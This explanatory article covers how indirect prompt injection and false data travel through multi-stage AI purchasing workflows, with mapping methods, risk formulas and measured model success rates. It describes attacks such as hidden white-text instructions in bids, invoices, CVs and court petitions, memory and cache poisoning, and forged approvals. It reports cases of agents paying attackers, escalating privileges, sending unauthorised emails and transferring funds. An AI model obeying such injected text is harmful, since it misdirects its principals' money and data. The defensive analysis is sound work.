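# How injected instructions spread through multi-stage AI workflows in procurement and approval

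## Multi-stage AI workflows and instructions hidden in documents

A multi-stage AI workflow is a business process in which several AI models work in sequence, each using the output of an earlier one. In a purchasing department, one model may read the suppliers' documents, another compare the offers, another approve the choice and another place the order. Much of the text that enters such a process comes from people outside the company, and any of them can hide an instruction to the model in it, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The hidden instruction may alter an early result, and the model that places the order may act on that result several steps later without having read the original document.

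People have hidden instructions to AI systems in real documents. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that a Brazilian court fined two lawyers who had put white text on the white background of a petition, telling the court's AI systems to review the petition without challenging it. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described an invoice email with a hidden block that told the AI summarising it to add a false priority task about changing a vendor's payment details. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the aim was to get an employee to wire money to the attacker.

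### Models, agents, stages and handoffs

A large language model predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it only produces text. An agent is a model combined with software that lets the model act. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps a memory over several exchanges, makes and carries out plans, and changes something outside itself through tools or messages to other agents.

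The tool call connects the text to the action. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The model receives the user's request and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Some systems also add documents from a database, and some have the model reason out a plan. The model then writes a tool call, which names a program and gives the values to run it with, such as a supplier number to look up or an amount to pay. Ordinary software runs the program and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model has accumulated so far. The model rereads the whole context and writes the next call, repeating this until it produces a final answer.

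A stage is one step of a workflow, with its own inputs, outputs and permissions. A model, a program or a person may perform it. A handoff is whatever one stage passes to the next, such as a summary, a form, a score, a file or a stored record. An outside source is any text the workflow reads that someone outside the organisation can write or alter.

Companies and researchers have built or specified AI agents for most stages of a purchase. The catalogue in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes one agent that compares supplier bids and puts them into a common format, another that finds suppliers, and a third that writes summaries for management. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test of specialised office agents, the procurement approver must choose a decision from a fixed list (such as approve, reject or ask for documents) and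 give a reason. *Flowr* (2026) describes an ordering agent for supermarket chains that selects suppliers by price history and delivery record and writes purchase orders, which a human supervisor reviews.

### One stream of text

A language model has no fixed separation between its instructions and the documents it reads, whereas a person reading a contract knows that a sentence in it is not an order from the boss. Software joins the system prompt, the user's request and the supplier's document into a single sequence before the model processes any of it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft wrote in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) that the model cannot tell which parts of this sequence came from which source. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) similarly explains that trusted instructions and outside data pass through the same layers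 of the model, and that no hard boundary in its architecture keeps them apart.

Developers mark the parts of a model's input with separators or with labels such as "document". But these marks are more text in the same input, and the model may ignore them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

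Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database never reads a value as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that this solution can't simply be carried over, because inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour its instructions, or marking the data more clearly, makes attacks less likely to succeed. Filters for known phrases fail when an attacker rewords the text. He thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete fix.

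In a direct injection the attacker types to the model, while in an indirect injection the attacker has no access to the system and writes something that the system later reads. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 17 studied direct injection and 20 studied indirect injection. A supplier that injects instructions is an indirect attacker, because it cannot open the company's purchasing software but has been invited to send the company documents.

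A model may read an injected instruction and carry on with its own task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports a test by the security company Zscaler, which had found a fake documentation page with hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a licence key from the attacker. Zscaler ran its own agent against the page with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. That is a small share, but a company runs its workflow on one or two particular models, so its risk depends on which ones it uses.

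### A laptop purchase in five stages

Suppose a company wants new laptops, receives three bids and buys from one bidder for 48,000 euros. The purchase goes through five stages.

| Stage | What it reads | What it passes on | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Bids and their attachments, emails from bidders | One form per bid (price, specification, warranty, delivery, bank account) and a short summary | Nothing outside the purchase |
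| Supplier check | The forms, bidders' websites, the company's supplier file | A risk grade and a note for each bidder | The supplier file |
| Comparison | Forms, grades, product reviews | Scores and a recommended bidder | Nothing outside the purchase |
| Approval | The recommendation, the forms, the purchasing rules | Approve, reject or ask for documents | Release of the order |
| Order with payment | The approval and the chosen bidder's form | A purchase order and a payment | The company's money |

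Together, the stages read 20 outside items: three bids, six data sheets, three warranty certificates, three emails in which bidders answer questions, three websites and two pages of product reviews. The approval and order stages read none of these directly and get all their information about the bidders through handoffs.

The employee who wants the laptops signs the request. If the price is above 50,000 euros, a second person must also sign before the order goes out. The price used for this check is a value on the intake form. If the intake model left out a delivery charge of 3,000 euros, a purchase of 51,000 euros would appear to cost 48,000 euros and would not require the second signature.

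Suppose one bidder's offer contains an extra sentence, in white type at the foot of a page, instructing any AI that evaluates the bid to record the offer as meeting every requirement. In fact, the company wants a three-year warranty and this bidder offers only two years. A person sees an empty margin, but the program that extracts text from the file ignores colour, so the intake model receives the sentence along with the prices.

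The intake model may ignore the instruction hidden in the bid, which ends the attack. It may also repeat the instruction in its summary, perhaps only because the summary is thorough. The comparison model, which never opened the bid, then receives the bidder's instruction in a document written by the company's own system. Experiments have measured how often models act on such text or pass it on.

The intake model may instead follow the instruction hidden in white text and enter a three-year warranty on the form. The comparison stage then receives an ordinary-looking entry without the hidden sentence, so there is no odd wording to search for. It awards the points for warranty and ranks the bidder first. The approval stage checks the recommended bid against the mandatory requirements and finds that it meets them all. The order goes out and the payment follows, because every stage after intake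 did its job properly but relied on the wrong warranty value.

Attackers have tried to manipulate agents' conclusions as well as payments. In the other campaign that Zscaler found, attackers hid text on an imitation of a cryptocurrency site to make agents treat it as authoritative and rank it first. Infosecurity Magazine reports that two models rated the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but none did when they could compare it with the genuine site. A comparison stage that sees the intake form but not the bid is in a similarly weak position, because it can't check the form against the original.

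The injected instruction can also spread through the supplier check, which can write to the supplier file. If it records there that this bidder passed every check, the note is a stored record, and the file is a write point, a place where a stage leaves text or values that later stages or later cases will read. When the company buys monitors six months later, the supplier check reads the note and grades the bidder accordingly, even though the laptop bid with its white sentence is not among the documents for that purchase. Chu describes the general pattern, in which a document corrupts an agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing visibly wrong at either time.

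In February 2026 Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant themselves in the memory of AI assistants, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. A stored link can be worse than stored text, because the linked document can change after someone has inspected the memory. *Caging the Agents* (2026) recounts a case in which an agent's memory file linked to a document that an outsider could still edit. The outsider later added instructions to the document, and the agent tried to shut down other agents, remove users from a chat server and send unauthorised emails.

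### Injection and false data

A dishonest bidder can claim a certificate that it does not hold. This claim is false data, meaning an untrue statement that gives the model no instruction. An injection is text in an outside source that a model treats as an instruction. The two need different remedies, because a model that resisted every injection would still copy the invented certificate onto the form. Checking with the body that issues the certificates would catch the false claim.

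The best count of hidden text in real documents comes from hiring. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that machines can extract but people cannot see. Their detector flagged 2,030, about 1%. They call this a lower bound, but their manual check found that roughly one flag in seven was a false alarm, so 1% is better treated as a rough figure. Instructions were rare, and more than 90% of the flagged CVs hid only content such as skills, qualifications or experience. Some of this content may have been true, since the study did not check whether applicants had the skills they listed.

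Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer this because screening software usually sorts a CV into fields before scoring it. A command to the model tends to get lost in the sorting, while an extra skill goes into the skills field and counts toward the score. *ResumeShield* (2026) presents this explanation as something the CV study reported, but it was a hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues had no data on who got an interview and ran no attacks on live systems. The explanation is still plausible, and the laptop purchase also begins with a stage that turns documents into fields.

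Wrong data can do this kind of damage without an attacker. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent handling a $45,000 invoice. The agent followed a written procedure that treated anything below $50,000 as routine, but current policy required the procurement department to review invoices above $25,000. The agent then looked up the vendor and passed over a procurement-review flag on its record because the procedure did not mention the flag. Next, it found the purchase order, which procurement had not yet approved, but it counted the check as passed when the amounts matched.

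Between the planted command and the plain lie there are cases that are harder to place. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, study text that a model mistakes for trusted data. Their definition is easiest to see in symbols. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the data that the system itself generates (the sender's address on an email, for instance), *U* the data that outsiders control, and *A* the attacker's text, placed inside *U*. An ordinary injection succeeds when

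LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, (*T*, *U*)),

which means that the model's output is almost what it would have been had the attacker's text stood among the instructions. In the other case

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*)).

Here the model continues the user's task but uses the attacker's values as if the system had verified them. In the laptop purchase, a bid might contain a passage that the model mistakes for an entry from the company's own supplier file. Choi and colleagues classify this as a form of indirect prompt injection, but it fits better here as false data with a forged origin because it gives the model no instruction. A defence that only stops data from acting as instructions will therefore not catch it.

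Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, challenge the distinction between data and commands in another way. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The sentence about the approval is not a command. If it is true, the agent should take it into account, and a defence that ignores everything outsiders write will reject real approvals along with invented ones. Similarly, a bid may mention that the purchasing manager has already cleared it. If no such clearance exists, the claim is false data, but it can have the same effect as a command.

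### The confused deputy

Both injection and false data matter because the workflow can do things that the bidder cannot. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this situation its name in computer security, using a story from the timesharing company Tymshare. Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and the operators had given it permission to save them in its own directory, which also held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. He had no authority to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the billing information was lost.

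Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, but no way to indicate which authority it was using when it opened a file. It had no bug in the usual sense. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users could then give the compiler a capability for their own output files, but not for the billing records, because they didn't have one for those.

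The order stage in the laptop purchase is a deputy of this kind. The company authorises it to pay, but the price, product and bank account come from the bidder through intake. Once they are in an approved form, nothing distinguishes the bidder's claims from the company's decisions. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) apply Hardy's idea to such chains in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. An agent with few permissions retrieves and summarises outside text, and an agent with more permissions accepts the summary without verifying the authority behind it. In one of their test attacks, the retrieved document contains a forged approval.

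Hardy could fix his compiler by changing how it received permissions. David C doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. At the order stage, that would mean assuming that a bidder can operate the payment program.

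## Mapping which outside text can reach which decision

A designer who assumes that a bidder can operate the payment program still needs to know which documents make that possible and which stages they pass through. A map of the workflow shows both. To draw one, the designer lists the outside sources, records what each stage can do, connects each stage to everything it reads, and traces the connections from each source to the decisions it can reach. The designer can do this before the workflow is built because it doesn't require testing a model.

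### Sources and permissions

The list of sources should name everyone who can write to each one, because the sender of a document is often not its only author. In the laptop purchase, a bidder writes its own bid but attaches the manufacturer's data sheet, which it can change before sending. An email may come from the bidder or from someone who has taken over its mailbox. The bidder's website may contain text from a web agency or customer comments. Anyone with an account, including a competitor, can write a product review.

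A single file can also contain text in several places. Brazil's National Justice Council (CNJ, 2026) lists the parts of a court filing where someone could put an instruction, including the body, attachments, hidden text, comments and metadata (details such as title and author). The designer should therefore check which of these parts the text-extraction program keeps. If it keeps comments and metadata, a bidder can put instructions for the intake model where nobody in the purchasing department is likely to look.

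Some internal records belong on the list too. The supplier check wrote parts of the supplier file after reading bidders' websites, though the file looks like the company's own data.

The next step is to record each stage's permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The entry for the order stage should therefore record whether the stage can add a new bank account, how much it can pay, and whether it can pay without an approval, rather than just "has access to the payment system".

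The map should also record whose permissions each stage uses. AppOmni, a company that sells security software for business applications, examined the AI agents in ServiceNow, a system that many companies use for internal requests. By default, these agents act with the permissions of the user who starts them. An agent that summarises requests can therefore do much more when an administrator starts it than when a clerk does.

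### Drawing the arrows

The workflow can now be drawn as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Every outside source, stage and write point is a point on the graph. An arrow runs from X to Y if Y reads something X wrote. A write point has arrows going in and coming out, and months may pass between the writing and the reading, as with the note in the supplier file that affects the later purchase of monitors.

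A source can reach a decision if a chain of arrows leads from one to the other. The easiest way to find every such chain is to work backwards. Start with a set *R*₀ that contains only the stage making the decision, then repeatedly add every point that has an arrow into the set:

*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ {x : x → y for some y in *R*ₖ}.

When a step adds nothing new, the outside sources in the set are the ones that can reach the decision.

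For the laptop payment, the trace starts at the order stage, which reads from approval and intake. Approval reads from comparison, and intake reads the 15 items that the bidders sent. Comparison reads from the supplier check and two pages of product reviews. The supplier check reads three websites and the supplier file. After four steps, the set of text that can reach the payment contains all 20 outside items, and the supplier file adds whatever outsiders wrote in earlier purchases.

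The graph is more useful if it shows whether a stage handles its documents together or separately. If the intake model reads all three bids in one context, a sentence hidden in one bid appears alongside the competitors' prices and may change their forms as well. If it reads each bid in a new session, the graph should have three intake points, with each bidder reaching only its own form.

Each arrow also needs a label that lists the fields it carries and marks the ones that can hold free text. An injection can travel word for word through free text, such as the intake summary. If an arrow carries only a score from 1 to 10, the injection may make that score wrong, but its text cannot pass to the next stage.

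### The map of the laptop purchase

The table shows how each group of sources can reach four of the decisions.

| Outside source | Supplier's grade | Recommended bidder | Need for a second signature | Bank account paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bids, attachments and emails (15 items) | Through the form | Through the form and summary | Through the price on the form | Through the account on the form |
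| Bidders' websites (3 items) | Directly | Through the grade and note | Only by changing who wins | Only by changing who wins |
| Product reviews (2 items) | No route | Directly | Only by changing who wins | Only by changing who wins |
| Documents from earlier purchases | Through the supplier file | Through the grade and note | Only by changing who wins | Only by changing who wins |

The bank account number skips three of the five stages: the supplier check, the comparison and the approval. It goes from the bid to the intake form, and the order stage reads it directly from the chosen bidder's form. A careful comparison stage would therefore do nothing to protect it.

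Whether a purchase needs a second signature depends on the price on the intake form, so a bidder who can make intake record a lower price can also prevent a second person from reviewing the purchase. This decision is easy to leave off a map because no model makes it.

The entry "only by changing who wins" depends on what the later stages pass on. Comparison now passes only scores and a name, and approval passes one of three fixed answers, so a sentence on a bidder's website cannot travel beyond comparison. The approver tested in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* also gives a reason for its decision. If comparison in the laptop workflow began to explain its recommendation, and approval passed a reason to the order stage, text from a website could reach the model that makes the payment. Someone might add both fields to make the records easier to read, without thinking of this as a security change.

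The one cell without a route is useful after an incident. If the supplier check gives a bidder a suspicious grade, investigators can leave the product reviews until last. But this only works if the map shows every connection, and in two real systems described below, few people would have drawn the dangerous one.

A route on the map shows that the source could affect the decision, but not how likely a model is to follow an injected instruction or how often anyone tries to inject one.

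### Why every stage can pass while the path fails

The usual way to review an AI agent is to look at what that agent can do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a clear example. Meta considers three properties that an agent may have:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state (for example, edit a record) or communicate externally.

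The rule allows an agent at most two of these within one session. An agent that needs all three must be supervised by a person or through another reliable check.

Meta explains the rule with an email assistant. A spam message contains an instruction to send the private contents of the user's inbox to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send a message to a stranger only after a person has checked the draft.

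In the laptop purchase, intake complies with the rule because it reads the bids but can't change anything outside the purchase. Comparison reads reviews and confidential offers but changes nothing, and approval can release an order but reads no outside document, so both also comply. The order stage has access to the payment system and can spend money, but it reads only the company's own approval and form, so it appears to have only B and C. The supplier check breaks the rule because it reads websites, has access to the supplier file and can write to it. If the company corrects this by having an employee confirm each new entry in the file, every stage passes.

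The bid with the hidden sentence still gets through. Intake supplies the untrustworthy input, and the order stage supplies the access and the power to spend. In symbols, let *P*(*v*) be the set of properties that stage *v* has. The rule requires that *P*(*v*) contain at most two properties for each stage. But the attacker can use everything along the path *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ, which is

*P*(*v*₁) ∪ *P*(*v*₂) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*v*ₙ).

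This union can contain all three properties even when no single stage does. For the intake and order stages, the union is {A} ∪ {B, C} = {A, B, C}.

The better reading of the rule is that the order stage never complied, because the form it reads contains a bidder's claims and is therefore untrustworthy input. Parts of Meta's text support this reading. Meta advises developers to stop an attack from completing the chain from A through B to C. Its example of an agent with only B and C, a programming assistant, filters everything it reads by who originally wrote it. The same filter at the order stage would show that the bidder wrote the account number. But a reviewer can easily miss that the order stage breaks the rule, because Meta counts properties within a session, and a session with a fresh context restarts the count. In a multi-stage workflow, every stage may start with a fresh context,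 which the handoff then fills with the results of earlier stages.

The rule's aim is also too narrow for a purchasing workflow. Meta intends it to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection and counts misinformation in an agent's response among the less serious ones. That ranking makes sense when an assistant's answer goes to a person who can question it. In a multi-stage workflow, one stage's response is the next stage's input, so misinformation such as a false warranty entry can lead to a purchase.

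However the three properties are interpreted, every path that ends in an order will have all of them, because a company cannot buy anything without reading offers and spending money. The path test is therefore useful for showing where checks are needed, not for forbidding such paths. The graph then shows whether the checks are in the right place. Checks protect a decision only if every route from the source to that decision passes through at least one of them. In graph theory, a set of points with this property is called a cut. For the bank account, a check immediately before payment is a cut, but a check during comparison is not.

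### Hidden text in real documents

Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1% of CVs across two collections. Their detector flagged 1.19% of 83,277 CVs from July 2024 to November 2025 and 0.91% of 113,405 CVs from July 2019 to December 2025. Of the flagged CVs, 90.5% in the first collection and 95.7% in the second had hidden content without any instruction. That leaves roughly 140 CVs with a hidden instruction, or about one in 1,400 of all the CVs.

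In the older collection, the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, reached about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Duke University's announcement of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, describes the trend as accelerating quickly. That fits the estimated number of such CVs in the newer collection, which grew because more people applied, but the share fell there too. Applicants were already hiding skills and job descriptions in 2019, before screening with language models became common, presumably to get past keyword searches.

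The true share of CVs with hidden text could be higher than 1%. Zhang and colleagues inspected 100 CVs that both of their detection methods had passed and found nothing hidden, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of the passed CVs. Figures from companies that screen applications vary. The Independent reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup found hidden text in roughly 10% of the CVs its new AI system scanned, and that the company's head of AI solutions thought the figure for all CVs was probably in single digits. The hiring platform Greenhouse put its figure at about 1%.

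A company can't rely on a general injection detector to measure its own rate of hidden text. Zhang and colleagues tried three on a set of 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained confirmed hidden text. PromptGuard found 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged almost all of the clean CVs. These detectors check for suspicious wording, and a hidden list of skills reads like any other. The methods that worked better checked for text that a program could extract but a person could not see on the page.

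There is some experimental evidence that inserted text can help an applicant. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that adding self-praise to CVs, without adding any qualifications, raised a candidate's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality.

These rates are only a rough guide to suppliers' bids. A bidder may have a stronger reason to cheat than a job applicant because it may have much more money at stake. But it also has more to lose if caught, since it signs a contract and may hope to sell to the same company again. It isn't clear which matters more.

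Outside hiring, few cases are known in official documents, but those few are well recorded. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* dates the judgment on the Brazilian petition with white text to 12 May 2026 and puts the value of the claim at R$842,500.87. According to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), the court in Parauapebas imposed a joint penalty of 10% of that value, which comes to about R$84,250.

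Accounts of the petition differ on whose AI system the lawyers wanted to influence. OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says it was the court's system, Galileu. But Elias, Matias Advogados describe an instruction to prepare a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. Preparing a defence is the other side's job, so the lawyers may have meant to influence their opponent's software. A bid can likewise enter several workflows at one company, such as the legal department's contract-review tool and the purchasing software, so the map should include all of them.

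In the Parauapebas case, Galileu found the white text while the judge was reviewing the petition, according to the security company JetStream. A labour court in Bahia sanctioned another lawyer for a hidden instruction that Galileu also detected, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). Courts can only punish hidden text that has been found, so these two cases don't show how often such text goes unnoticed.

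### Attacks that crossed several stages

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. It divides an attack into seven phases, from getting text into a model's context to causing the harm the attacker wants. The phases describe the attacker's progress rather than the steps of a business process, so an attack with four phases may involve only one model. The abstract gives 21 attacks with four or more phases, the introduction gives 15, and the table adds up to 22. The 15 matches the table's count for 2025 and 2026 alone.

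In a chain of stages, the most important phase of an attack is what Brodt and colleagues call lateral movement, in which the attack spreads from its point of entry to other agents, users or applications. It occurs in 11 of their 36 cases: none of the three from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024, and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The increase may reflect a real trend, but they chose prominent cases, so the proportions do not measure how common such attacks are. In four of the 11 cases, the attack spread through the compromised system's broad permissions. Only one case, AgentFlayer, has the label "pipeline". In that attack, text in a ticket from the project-tracking program Jira reached the coding assistant Cursor and exposed credentials.

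Most of the 36 cases are researchers' demonstrations. The clearest financial loss among them involved Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, someone persuaded it to transfer $47,000. The case shows that a model with control over money can be talked into paying, but the person wrote to the agent directly, without going through a document or handoff.

#### A low-level request in ServiceNow

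In the ServiceNow demonstration, an injection passed from a weak agent to a stronger one. AppOmni's researcher created a user who could submit support tickets but not read other people's, and put an instruction in the description of one ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise that ticket, the agent enlisted a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent read a ticket that the user had no right to see and copied its contents into the user's own ticket. In other tests, the researcher got agents to give a user the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

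Nobody had to connect the two agents deliberately. By default, ServiceNow puts agents published to the same channel on the same team, makes each agent discoverable to its teammates, and uses models that support this discovery. A map drawn from the company's written procedures would not have shown a connection between the agent that categorises tickets and the one that changes records. The designer would have had to check the live system's settings to find it.

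ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as serious. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident. The attack also depended on agents that could use their tools without supervision, and AppOmni recommends that a person confirm each sensitive action. Still, the test used the product's own agents and reached records that the attacker could not open, so it is good evidence that such a route can exist in ordinary business software.

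#### A shared cache at Cline

Someone published an unauthorised version of software from Cline, which makes an AI tool for programmers. In December 2025, Cline had added an AI model that read and sorted the problem reports users submit to its public code repository on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit one. Rizwan's (2026) *Post-mortem*, written for Cline, explains that on GitHub the sorting stage could read the code and write to the problem reports, but could not change the code. It could, however, run commands on the temporary machine it worked on.

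Another automated process published a new version of Cline each night and held the credentials to do it. The sorting and publishing processes did not hand work to each other, but they shared a cache of downloaded files kept for reuse. An attacker who took control of the sorting stage could leave altered files in the cache, and the publishing process would later load them and run the attacker's code with its publishing credentials. On the map, the cache was a write point that connected an outside source to the power to publish software.

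The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and made it public on 9 February after getting no useful reply. He reports in *Clinejection*, published under the name adnanthekhan, that the model followed his injected instruction in every attempt on a copy of the repository. Within 30 minutes of publication, Cline removed the sorting process and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, an unknown person used the still-valid credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. That version was available for about eight hours and installed a harmless second program without the user's consent. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data.

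The unauthorised release did happen, and it probably began with the problem report, but it isn't certain that this person got the credential through an injection. Khan found traces of tampering with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He considered the sorting stage the most obvious way in but could not confirm it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the flaw as "reportedly exploited", and Rizwan's account explains how the credential could have been stolen but doesn't establish how it was.

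Cline later stopped using the cache in every process that handles publishing credentials, which removed the arrow from the map. The laptop workflow has a similar connection in its supplier file. A designer can look for others by listing the storage that stages share, including caches, folders, search indexes and logs that a model reads, even if no stage is supposed to use them to communicate.

#### Losses in procurement

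None of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues reviewed is a purchasing workflow, and neither the ServiceNow test nor the Cline release involved paying a supplier. The invoice email that Barracuda found was an attempt to redirect a supplier's payment, but it does not show that any money was lost. Companies may still have lost money this way without the cases being recorded. A company that bought the wrong laptops because of a false warranty entry might blame a reading error and never look for white text in the bid.

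## Estimating the risk from many sources and repeated attempts

The risk to the laptop payment depends on how many of the 20 outside items carry an injection and how often a model follows one. Nobody has measured these rates for purchasing, so the estimate must start with assumed values.

### A formula for one purchase

Let *q* be the share of outside items that carry an injection, *s* the chance that an injection succeeds once a model reads it, and *n* the number of items in a purchase. An item does damage only if it carries an injection and the injection works, which has probability *qs*. If the items are independent of one another, all *n* of them are harmless with probability (1 − *qs*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

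*P* = 1 − (1 − *qs*)ⁿ.

Suppose that *q* is 1% and *s* is 5%. Then *qs* is 0.0005, or one in 2,000, and for a purchase that involves reading 20 items, *P* = 1 − 0.9995²⁰, which is about 1%. A company that makes 1,000 such purchases reads 20,000 items and should expect 10 successful injections.

When *qs* is this small, *P* is close to *n* × *q* × *s*, so an error in any of the three numbers changes *P* by about the same proportion. The value of *q* is especially uncertain. If injections are as rare in bids as hidden instructions were in CVs, about one in 1,400, the expected number of successes in 1,000 purchases falls from 10 to 0.7.

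### Adding handoffs and stored records

If *s* describes only the model that reads the document, the designer must also account for the handoffs between that model and the decision. If there are three handoffs and each passes on half of the injections it receives, 12.5% (0.5³) reach the decision, and the expected number of successes falls from 10 to 1.25.

A second route to the same decision raises the risk again. If two independent routes each let an injected instruction through with probability 12.5%, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.875², or 23.4%. Routes in a real workflow often share a stage, as in the laptop purchase, where the intake model writes both the form and the summary. If the two routes share their first handoff and separate afterwards, the chance falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.75²), or 21.9%.

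The 50% is only an example, and the next section covers what experiments have measured. A single figure also hides the difference between hidden instructions and false values. A summary may leave out the bidder's hidden sentence, but later stages will probably copy a false three-year warranty exactly as it appears on the form, so the handoffs may not reduce that risk at all.

A false note in a stored record can affect later purchases. The supplier check reads three websites for each purchase and then writes to the supplier file. With the same assumed values, the chance that at least one website corrupts the file is 1 − 0.9995³, or 0.15%, which gives 1.5 false notes in 1,000 purchases. If the supplier check rereads each note in 12 later purchases, and the note changes the outcome in half of them, the 1.5 notes affect nine later purchases. The websites are only three of the 20 items, but through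 the file they affect almost as many purchases as all 20 do directly.

If later cases read a false record *m* times and each reading changes the outcome with probability *v*, the record adds *mv* bad cases on average to the original one. Here, it adds 12 × 0.5 = 6. If the company deleted each note after three readings, it would add 1.5.

### Measured success rates of current models

The best current models follow far fewer than 5% of injections in general tests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from Anthropic's tests of its Claude models on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts, and 2.0% of the time when they had 15 attempts. For the earlier Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Models from other companies did worse. Within 15 attempts, attackers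 succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

By December 2026, Google's newest models had reached a similar level. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's attack success rates within 15 attempts as 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at the other end of the range, at 94.3%. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which a company can run on its own computers. A purchasing department might choose such a model to keep bids confidential and end up with one that is much easier to manipulate.

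The December results may not be comparable with those from July. Opus 5's 2.0% would have put it ahead of both Google models, and the changelog of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* mentions a version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, so the test has probably changed. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a result from OpenAI in which 2.87% of attacks succeeded. That figure can be compared with Gray Swan's only if both tests allow the same number of attempts.

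The software around a model can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Opus 4.8 had a success rate of 0.5% in the general test, but VentureBeat reports that single attempts in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards.

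The newest browser result looks much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if these scenarios were a random sample, the result would be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 3% of similar scenarios.

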